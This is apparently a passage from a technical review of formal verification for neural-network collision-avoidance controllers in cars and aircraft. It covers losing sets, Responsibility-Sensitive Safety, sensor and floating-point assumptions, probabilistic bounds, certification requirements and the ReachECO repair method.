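Now suppose that the controller decides only every T seconds and may also accelerate, at up to A. If it makes the worst choice, the gap shrinks by vT + AT²/2 before the next decision, and the closing speed rises to v + AT. The state is free only if the remaining gap is still long enough for braking:

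p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s and A = 2 m/s², the car gains 10.25 metres on the one in front and then needs another 27.6 metres to brake from 21 m/s. The state is therefore free when the gap is above about 37.8 metres and critical when it is between 25 and 37.8 metres. The table shows how much choice the controller has at this closing speed.

| Gap | Actions that keep the collision avoidable |
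|---|---|
| 25 m or less | None |
| 26 m | Braking at about 7.1 m/s² or more |
| 30 m | Braking at about 3.8 m/s² or more |
| 36 m | Braking, holding speed, or accelerating at up to about 0.7 m/s² |
| Over 37.8 m | Any |

If the gap is 30 metres and the network accelerates at 2 m/s², half a second later the gap is 19.75 metres and a collision is unavoidable. Even if the network brakes fully from then on, the cars collide 1.2 seconds later at about 11 m/s. The network makes three correct decisions in that time, so an engineer who examined only the last decision before the crash would find no fault.

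Deciding more often makes the critical band narrower. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car is free above 27.5 metres, so the band is 2.5 metres wide instead of 12.8. But the boundary at 25 metres doesn't move, because it depends only on the brakes.

### Why proofs leave out lost starting states

A closed-loop safety claim covers every starting state in some set. If even one of those states is lost, the claim is false for every controller. A verifier would then report a real counterexample that is not evidence of a flaw in the network. For this reason, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* starts its cruise-control proofs outside the losing set, and VerSAILLE requires the network to act correctly only inside an invariant.

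In a lost state, every action ends in a collision, so training the network to choose different actions there cannot prevent one. A training loss that counts these collisions can therefore never reach zero. Training can, however, teach the network to act earlier, so that the vehicle enters lost states less often.

ART does not have this problem because its properties concern only the network's output. A turn satisfies property 3 even when it comes too late to prevent a collision.

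Engineers can also exclude too many situations. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, so the paper's model assumes that every obstacle appears far enough away for the car to brake. In each round of the model, the obstacle may take any position, and the analysis then discards the run if the car could no longer stop in time.

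This allows a proof that a faulty controller is safe. The faulty controller brakes only if one more period of acceleration would make the car hit the obstacle during that period. With the numbers used above and an obstacle 30 metres ahead, it lets the car accelerate, and half a second later no action can prevent a collision. But the model then assigns the obstacle a new position and keeps only runs in which it is at least 27.6 metres away, which in effect moves the obstacle out of the car's way.

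Selvaraj and colleagues describe a second mistake, in which the assumptions are so narrow that braking is the car's only possible action. The proof then provides no information about the controller. In the worst case, the assumptions exclude every run, and any safety requirement holds trivially. They prove conditions that rule out both mistakes. These conditions link the assumptions to the invariant used in the proof, so that a proof that meets them cannot succeed for a faulty controller merely because its faults do not appear in the model.

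Tests of driving systems need a similar exclusion. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places objects in a car's path and measures whether driving models react. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22 per cent of the samples from one dataset and 28 per cent from another. At longer look-ahead times, it could prevent every collision. The calculation considers only braking along the recorded path, so swerving might have prevented some of the collisions counted as unavoidable. Excluding these samples changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points.

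### Aircraft with limited turn rates

An aeroplane cannot stop, so its losing set depends on how quickly it can turn or climb. Adler and Jeannin, in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, work out where a stationary intruder, such as a hovering drone, is safe from an ownship that turns at one of the ACAS Xu rates. An ownship with speed v and turn rate ω, in radians per second, flies along a circle of radius R = v/ω. If the intruder is straight ahead at a distance d, it is √(R² + d²) from the centre of that circle. For the ownship to miss it by more than 500 feet,

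d > √((R + 500)² − R²).

At 200 feet per second, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second has a radius of about 3,820 feet, and d must be more than about 2,020 feet, or ten seconds of flight. If the ownship could make only weak turns, d would have to be more than about 2,810 feet. The calculation assumes that the turn starts immediately and follows a perfect arc. For future work, Adler and Jeannin propose a larger region that would allow for a delay and an imprecise path.

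The losing set also depends on what a moving intruder may do. Bak and Tran assume the intruder flies straight. An intruder that chases the ownship, flies faster and turns at least as quickly can catch it from any starting position. Every state is then in the losing set, and no network could be proved safe. A proof against a hostile intruder therefore has to assume that the ownship has some advantage.

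In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues give the ownship stronger vertical acceleration than the intruder. In their two-dimensional game, the aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speeds, and the intruder tries to hit the ownship. At every step, each aircraft chooses a vertical acceleration in either direction, up to 0.2 pixels per second squared for the ownship and 0.15 for the intruder. If both start at the same height and vertical speed and the intruder follows every move, the ownship can accelerate away from it vertically at a relative 0.05 pixels per second squared. They are then 10 pixels apart vertically after 20 seconds but only 2.5 after 10, so a collision that the ownship can avoid when the aircraft are 20 seconds from meeting may be unavoidable when they are 10 seconds from meeting.

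Genin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of state in which no action by the ownship guarantees escape. In an "unsafe" state, the ownship may still avoid a collision if the intruder makes a mistake or is not hostile. In a "fail" state, a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

Their verification concentrates on the critical set. The abstract of their talk, *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022), describes this set as the regions where the controller's choice of action determines future safety. They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes by relative height, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict. Only 185,000 of these, or 0.8 per cent, were critical. A network that chooses correctly in every critical cube avoids every avoidable collision, so the solver did not have to examine the others.

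The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning. The solver proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, about 12 per cent, and found counterexamples in more than 90 per cent of the others. Some of these counterexamples may be spurious, because Genin and colleagues replaced the curved boundary of the unsafe region with a conservative stepped approximation. In a random sample, only 9.9 per cent of encounters entered a critical cube, so a simulation of ordinary encounters would only occasionally have tested the decisions that matter.

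### Computing the losing set

The cruise-control boundary is a one-line formula, but no program can compute the losing set exactly for every system. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* cites a 1995 result by Henzinger and colleagues on hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Whether a sufficiently general hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for all such systems in finite time. Exact answers are still possible for particular systems, such as the two-car model.

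In practice, the amount of computation required is usually the more immediate obstacle. Genin and colleagues' grid averages about 285 divisions in each of its three dimensions. At that resolution, a grid over the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would need about 1.9 trillion cells. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is in the region of inevitable collision. Sampling-based path planners therefore check only for obstacles, and may spend much of their running time exploring states from which a collision is already inevitable.

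An estimate of the losing set must not be too small, because the controller could then enter a lost state that the analysis classifies as safe. If the estimate is too large, a proof that the controller avoids it is still valid, but it also excludes some states from which a good controller could have prevented a collision. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximation methods either are too conservative or do not give a proper guarantee. The method in that paper guarantees safety for unlimited time in two special cases, but not in general.

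Another way to avoid computing the losing set is to find a set of safe states that some controller can always keep the system inside. No state in such a set is lost. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) expresses this condition in differential dynamic logic, the language VerSAILLE uses, as the statement that a suitable control input always exists. Its examples include a cruise controller that must keep a minimum distance. Proving the statement shows that a safe controller exists, but not whether a given neural network is one.

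### No collision caused by this car

When there are many other road users, a worst-case analysis treats almost every state as one in which a collision is unavoidable. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that this would make a robot in a crowd stop and wait too often, so they estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk. Other roboticists guarantee only that the robot will be at rest if an unavoidable collision happens. That may be enough in a corridor, but a car cannot simply stop on a motorway.

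*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS keeps the mathematical proof but weakens the guarantee from "no collision" to "no collision caused by this car". The stronger guarantee is impossible for a car in the middle lane with other cars all around it, because nothing it does can prevent a collision if they steer into it. A rule against entering such situations would keep the car off every road with more than two lanes.

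Their model for this is the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about one another. RSS turns these assumptions into five rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way; others have to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
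5. Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test driving cannot replace such rules. To show that a car causes at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, its developers would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

For the first rule, the rear car must keep at least the distance

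v_r ρ + a_acc ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a_acc its maximum acceleration during that time, b_r the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and b_f the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero, and the earlier numbers again give 37.8 metres.

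The difference appears when both cars are moving, for example at 25 m/s. If the front car always keeps its speed, the closing speed is zero and any gap is enough. RSS assumes that the front car may brake hard at any moment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes sample values of ρ = 0.3 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², which give a required distance of about 50 metres.

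Once the gap is too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or more until the gap is long enough again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses. If all road users keep to the assumptions and respond as the rules require, no accidents occur.

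Hasuo describes this as a contract in which each car follows the rules and relies on the others to do the same. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by one that does not. The rules then help to determine who is liable, which matters to manufacturers, but they do not protect the passengers in that collision.

### Objections to RSS

The proof depends on quantities a car cannot know exactly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, with support from Intel. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has much better brakes and grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be too cautious to be useful in dry summer weather.

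One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many narrow classes and prove safety within each. The car may still identify the wrong class. Even if it identifies the right one, cars that follow the rules can collide. In one of the proposal's examples, a car slides down an icy valley and up the far side, then slides back into the car behind it, even though that car had left a large gap.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the distance formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car would stop well before the point where the front car does, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car first gains a metre on the front car, so they collide if they start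 less than a metre apart. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b_r is less than b_f, and Koopman and colleagues supply a formula that covers it.

A car that violates an RSS distance may still be able to avoid a collision. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with versions based on physical limits, because the originals would exclude many near-crashes that a car could still avoid. Hasuo mentions a proposal to allow swerving as well as braking, which would shorten the required distances. Hasuo adds that each rule and its proof apply to one type of traffic situation, and that a complete set would have to cover a huge number of types.

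The most basic objection is to RSS's idea of responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign blame wrongly when a driver departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps other road users. It proposes measuring each road user's responsibility by how much their action reduces the options left to others. This is closer to what the losing set describes, because a car that takes away another's last safe action puts it in the losing set, with or without breaking a rule.

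## What the proofs assume about sensors, pilots and computer arithmetic

The boundary of the losing set depends on quantities that the vehicle has to measure. In the two-car model, a car that closes at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs a gap of more than 25 metres to avoid a collision. If the controller receives a closing speed of 20 m/s but the true speed is 21 m/s, the car needs more than 27.6 metres. At 26 metres, the controller can then do everything the proof requires and the car can still hit the one in front.

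Most of the proofs for aircraft assume that measurements are exact. Many also assume that pilots obey at once, that both aircraft move as the equations predict, that nothing happens between two checks, and that the computer calculates with real numbers.

### Positions and speeds

Aircraft locate each other mainly through transponders, radio devices that answer interrogations. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes the errors in the resulting measurements. The system calculates distance from the time a reply takes, and the reply contains the height in rounded steps. The bearing comes from small differences in the received signal, which are hard to measure, and its errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. TCAS interrogates an intruder every second or every five seconds, depending on the threat. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so radar or cameras must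 detect them.

An input–output property applies to the values the network receives, which may differ from the true ones. Property 3 covers intruders within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. If the measured bearing can be wrong by 3 degrees, an intruder inside that region can produce an input outside it, where the proof does not apply. Engineers can cover these inputs by proving the property out to 6.4 degrees, but only if the error has a known limit. The larger region may also contain inputs for which the required advisory is bad.

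ACAS X handles uncertainty differently. Its tracking software supplies several possible states with weights, and the system averages the table's scores over them and picks the advisory with the lowest average. A network that replaced the table would run once for each possible state, and the averaging could undo a proved property. Suppose the intruder is close ahead, either slightly to the right or slightly to the left, with equal weight. The system could then pick an advisory that has the lowest average score but not the lowest score in either state.

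| Possible state | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly right | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Intruder slightly left | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The network satisfies property 3 in both states because a turn scores best in each, but "clear of conflict" scores best when the scores are averaged. This can happen because property 3 combines its inequalities with "or". Properties that use only "and", such as property 10, still hold after averaging as long as every possible state lies in the region they cover.

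How much sensor error matters in practice is hard to say, because the developers' simulations did not separate its effect from other causes.

### Obedience to advisories

TCAS allows for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond. If the level aircraft is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the safe-region formula for ACAS X gives a guaranteed height gain after 20 seconds of 461 feet with no delay and 336 feet with a five-second delay. The 125-foot difference is more than the 100-foot vertical separation used to define a near mid-air collision. Small errors in carrying out a manoeuvre can also matter: in HorizontalCAS, a slight variation in the turn rate was enough to make a collision reachable.

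Pilots may also act against an advisory, and a proof that assumes they follow it perfectly doesn't cover those cases. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Procedures now give the advisory priority. Katz and colleagues quote estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both crews respond.

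### The model of motion

Sheikhi and Bak's simulations give the clearest measurement of how much an error in the motion model can raise the collision rate. Collisions were at least 50 times as frequent when the intruder turned instead of flying straight.

Proofs about one network and one intruder also leave out coordination between aircraft, penalties near the ground and encounters with several intruders. If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not turn left". ACAS X then adds a large penalty to the forbidden advisories, so the advisory it issues may not be the one with the best score in the table. It uses similar penalties to discourage descents near the ground. With several intruders, it scores each advisory by its worst result against any of them. In the review's example, two intruders are at equal distances on either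 side, and the system advises no manoeuvre because a turn either way could be equally bad. It could do this even if the network recommended a turn for each intruder alone.

A system can also work as designed and still not prevent a collision. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although, according to Katz and colleagues, TCAS "performed as intended". They see the accident as a reason to introduce ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters. The accident shows an operating limit of TCAS, which uses rules rather than a neural network, so it is not evidence about neural networks.

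### Between two checks

Several of the analyses check the distance only once per second. A larger required distance makes up for this. Suppose the aircraft are at least D feet apart at two successive checks and move w feet relative to each other in between, roughly in a straight line. In the worst case they are closest halfway, at a distance of √(D² − (w/2)²). To keep them 500 feet apart throughout, the checks have to show that

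D ≥ √(500² + (w/2)²).

The HorizontalCAS proof meets this condition easily. In Bak and Tran's analysis, w can reach 2,400 feet, which requires a limit of 1,300 feet, but their proof for fast ownships used 500 feet. Repeating the proof with 1,300 feet, plus about 10 feet for the bend in a turning path, would rule out collisions between checks. However, the search might then find paths that the smaller limit had excluded.

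### Bounding the probability of a collision

A reachable set shows that a collision is possible but not how likely it is. If pilots sometimes accelerate the wrong way, nearly every system has some sequence of mistakes that ends in a collision, so a proof that collisions are impossible will fail however rare that sequence is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision, for VerticalCAS networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

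In their model, each aircraft's acceleration is drawn at random every second. The intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, with equal probability. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the ownship accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 50 per cent, upwards at g/2 with probability 30 per cent and downwards at g/3 with probability 20 per cent. Every advisory takes effect one second late.

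The analysis works as follows:

1. Find every advisory possible in each cell, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis. Split cells with more than one possible advisory until they reach a minimum size.
2. Assign probability 1 to every cell that overlaps a near mid-air collision and 0 to the rest.
3. Recalculate the probability of each remaining cell c as

 P(c) = the largest value, over all advisories possible in c, of Σ pᵢ Pᵢ,

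 where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i (a combination of accelerations) and Pᵢ is the highest probability of any cell that this outcome can lead to.
4. Split cells where the result depends strongly on the choice of next cell or advisory, and repeat step 3 until the values settle.

Suppose an advisory has three outcomes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the worst cells they can lead to have collision probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20. The bound for that advisory is 0.015 + 0.003 + 0.04 = 0.058. If the network could also give another advisory somewhere in the cell, with a bound of 0.09, the cell's bound is 0.09. Because the calculation uses the worst cell for each outcome and the worst advisory for each cell, the result is never below the true collision probability in the model.

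The splitting in step 4 matters a lot. The table shows the highest bound for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second.

| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's advice changes | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
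| Also where next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The network is the same in every row. A bound of 1.0 is true but useless, and says nothing against the network.

The computation for the full model took about ten days. If both aircraft start in level flight with 40 seconds to go, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0473. The bound for the worst starting state, with both aircraft descending fast, is 0.0605, or about one in 17. These figures are not accident rates, because every encounter in the model brings the aircraft close horizontally and the bounds apply to the worst starting states. The original lookup table gave only slightly lower probabilities under the same model, which suggests that most of the risk comes from the assumed errors of pilots and intruders and little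 from replacing the table with networks.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the acceleration in each second is independent of the others. A pilot in the model who gets an advisory wrong usually corrects the mistake a second later, and the probability of five wrong seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A real crew that follows a controller's conflicting instruction, as one did at Überlingen, may keep going the wrong way for much longer. The bound is proved only for the model and may be too low for a system in use.

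### Why a small probability is not a proof for all inputs

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* analyzes a single decision. It assumes that the network's inputs are Gaussian and divides the input space into boxes. A verifier sorts the boxes into those where the property always holds, those where it never holds, and those the verifier cannot decide. The total probability of the boxes where the property always holds is a lower bound on the probability that the network satisfies it. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes where it never holds from 1 gives an upper bound. To avoid unnecessary splits, the program samples inputs near the boundary between good and bad outputs and uses a regression tree fitted to them to choose where to split.

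This took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes for each of nine ACAS Xu networks. The property is the altered version of property 2, in which "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory. The probability of violating it was between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent for one network and between 0 and 1.5 per cent for another.

A failure probability depends heavily on the assumed input distribution. If a network fails only when one normally distributed input is more than three standard deviations above its mean, the probability of failure is 0.13 per cent. If the real mean is one standard deviation higher than assumed, the probability rises to 2.3 per cent, about 17 times as much. A proof for all inputs in a region holds under every distribution on that region, including one chosen by an opponent.

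Turning a probability for single decisions into one for whole encounters also requires a model of how successive decisions depend on each other. In Bak and Tran's tail chase, the network advised right turns for 54 seconds. Inputs like those in the chase are a tiny part of the input space, but an aircraft that meets one is likely to meet another at its next decision.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

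Most network proofs treat weights and scores as real numbers, but computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

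Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic and can switch the network to wrong answers. A network designed to fail in 32-bit arithmetic classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another network, run on the same graphics processor with the same software, switched between right and wrong answers depending on whether it processed images singly or in batches of ten.

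Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including DeepPoly, which ART uses. All ten missed the precision trigger and the hardest of three order triggers. The verifiers bounded the real-number result correctly, but the deployed network computed a different result. Interval analysis does cover the deployed network if both use the same precision, rounding and order of operations, so a fixed, predictable computer makes the problem much easier.

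These networks were deliberately built to exploit rounding error, and nobody has shown a comparable failure in an ACAS Xu network. For a neuron with 50 inputs, a standard bound puts the 32-bit rounding error at no more than about three millionths of the sum of the absolute values of its terms, whatever the order of addition. The triggers add and subtract numbers in the millions to leave a result near 1, so the error can be as large as the result. Later layers can magnify an error, but an engineer can bound the total and require the property to hold by a larger margin. The margin that ART needs for strict inequalities could also serve this purpose. ART's correctness loss is itself subject to rounding error, so a loss of zero proves the property only if the program rounds every bound outwards or includes a sufficient margin.

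Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the machine. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases through positive values, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003, the third representable number above 15. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right in 11 per cent of cases, wrong in 3 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and an ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights.

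Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, may be a better choice for avionics. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding errors have known limits, which makes it possible to prove properties of the deployed network.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Before airlines can use a collision avoidance system, the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe must agree on performance standards, according to the review by Katz and colleagues. For ACAS X, these standards include the logic itself as computer code. Authorities then approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft, and set procedures and training for pilots and controllers.

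Developers rely on evidence that a proof of ten input–output properties does not supply, much of it statistical. They simulate large numbers of encounters drawn from models of real traffic, some based on nine months of US radar data. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Developers also count needless alerts and reversals, because pilots lose trust in a system that produces too many. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary operations, which led to changes in the alerts and the tracking. After approval, the equipment broadcasts a report whenever it issues an advisory to manoeuvre, and authorities use these reports to look for faults.

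Neural networks raise further questions because their behaviour comes from data as well as written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes existing software standards as insufficient for this reason. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing additional guidance. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists what an authority might ask an applicant: what the system must not be used for, how the developers chose and labelled the data, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, whether the human's role is realistic, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. An ART proof would help to answer the question about verification, but the applicant would still have to justify the use of 10,000 uniformly drawn training points.

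*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, found that formal proofs can support several certification objectives, including stability and intended behaviour. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, a far less critical task than collision avoidance.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* goes through EASA's objectives for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. One objective requires a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Two others require verifying both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft against the requirements. The network combined with stored table entries meets them by matching the lookup table at every grid point. However, this implementation rounds states between grid points to the nearest one, whereas the original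 systems interpolate, so a perfect match is guaranteed only at the grid points.

The research systems are also much smaller than the real ones. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers 0 to 600 knots. VerticalCAS covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard for ACAS Xa covers up to 10,000. At a similar spacing, a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

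Computer arithmetic matters again when verifying the version of the network installed on the aircraft. The draft standard ED-324 requires an applicant to show that the installed network reproduces the trained one, and *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) addresses how to do this. If the installed network matches the trained one exactly, or within a known error, a proof about the trained network can carry over.

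The European rules are not yet final. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. This first proposal would therefore apply to networks that imitate a lookup table but not to controllers like Trainify's, which learn by reinforcement. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June does cover reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present.

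## Repairs and fallback systems for the cases that remain

Training can end with some properties unproved, as it did for ART on the Collision Detection benchmark, and a network that satisfies every property can still steer an aircraft into a collision. In either case, engineers can change the controller's decisions in selected states, store the correct answers for inputs it gets wrong, or have a verified second controller take over when a situation becomes dangerous.

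### Tracing a failure back to the decision that caused it

Blocking every action that leads directly to a collision is often too late, because a decision several steps earlier may have already made the collision unavoidable. ReachECO, the program presented in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), searches for that earlier decision.

ReachECO repairs controllers that choose one action for each cell of a grid, like those of Trainify and BBReach. In the experiments, the controllers consist of small Boolean lookup tables instead of neurons with real-valued weights. Gradient descent can still train them, but the finished controller is a digital circuit. A repair can therefore change the output in one cell without changing it in any other.

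The program repeats these steps:

1. Compute boxes that enclose every state the system can reach at the next decision.
2. Look for failing boxes. A box fails if its action might lead to an unsafe state before the next decision, or to a state already known to be lost at the next decision.
3. For each failing box, search for another action that keeps the system safe for one decision.
4. If there is none, go back to the box it came from, one decision earlier, and search for actions that keep the system safe for two decisions. Continue backwards in this way, adding one decision to the search each time.
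5. Choose one action per cell so that every failure found so far has a safe continuation, and stay close to the original controller. Resume step 1 at the earliest decision that the change affects.

The cruise-control experiment shows why the program has to go back. It uses the earlier two-car model, with a decision every 0.1 seconds and accelerations of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, about ten times what a real car can achieve. Suppose the gap is 9 metres, the closing speed is 40 m/s, and the controller reacts one decision too late.

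| Decision | Gap | Closing speed | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m | 40 m/s | Hold speed |
| 2 | 5 m | 40 m/s | Full braking |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 30 m/s | Full braking, but the cars collide |

ReachECO first detects the failure at decision 3, where no action helps. At decision 2, even full braking leads to the same collision. Full braking at decision 1 avoids it, with a gap of 5.5 metres at 30 m/s, then 3 metres at 20 m/s, then 1.5 metres at 10 m/s. The repair therefore replaces "hold speed" with "brake" in that one cell.

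A gap of 5 metres at 40 m/s is in the losing set. If the program's list of lost states had included it, the program would have found the fault at decision 1 without looking further ahead. The program can extend this list during the repair by adding any box from which every available action leads only to states already listed.

Separate failures can require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO therefore records all the safe continuations it finds for each failure, and a constraint solver looks for a combination without conflicts. If there is none, the program searches from an earlier point in some of the conflicting failures.

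### What the theorems cover and what "unknown" means

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. One of them, the soundness theorem, guarantees that a controller that ReachECO certifies never enters an unsafe state in the model during the stated number of decisions. The guarantee also covers the time between decisions, and it holds for unlimited time if the reachable set has stopped growing.

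The termination theorem guarantees that the program eventually stops, whereas retraining on counterexamples has no such guarantee. The program stops because there are finitely many cells and actions, so there are finitely many possible controllers, and each new requirement rules out the one that just failed. The theorem assumes that the solver finds a combination whenever one exists.

The completeness theorem is relative to ReachECO's own bounds. If the search tries every action, and some controller on the same grid passes ReachECO's safety check from every starting box, the program returns a certified controller. Trying every action usually takes too long, so the experiments use a short list, such as eleven levels of acceleration or full braking alone. The theorem then covers only controllers that keep the original action or take one from the list.

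When ReachECO returns "unknown", it has found no repair with its current bounds, grid and list of actions. The original controller may be safe, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. A finer grid or one more action might allow a repair. A starting box may also contain a lost state, in which case no controller can pass.

### Certified controllers for cars and a spacecraft

Before repair, each of the five cruise controllers collided in 12 to 33 per cent of its 1,000 test runs. The starting boxes for the proof covered states in which the cars were less than 100 metres apart and closing. They included no states from which a collision is unavoidable, and about 96 per cent of the states in that range from which it is avoidable. ReachECO certified all five controllers as safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions had carried a large penalty.

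The missing 4 per cent probably lies along the curved edge of the losing set, where boxes do not fit. A wrong decision is most dangerous in these states, and the proof covers only those that a car can reach from one of the starting boxes.

Knowing the losing set greatly affected the running time. The next table gives averages for a smaller set of starting states, with gaps below 30 metres.

| What ReachECO knew about the losing set | Time for repair and proof |
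|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the collision states | 163 s |
| What it learned during the repair | 29 s |
| A part computed beforehand | 11 s |
| What it learned, with full braking as the only new action | 5 s |
| The exact set | 3 s |

The 3 seconds are a best case, because few systems have a losing set that a one-line formula can describe. For gaps up to 100 metres, the repair took 2 seconds with the exact losing set. Without it, the search had to look at least eleven decisions ahead, which was feasible only when full braking was the sole alternative, and the repair took 19 seconds.

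In the second experiment, Car2D, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but its reachable set included an unsafe state at the third time step. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells and certified it after 42 seconds. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells. The experiment does not settle whether the original controller had a rare fault that the tests missed or the bounds were too loose to prove it safe.

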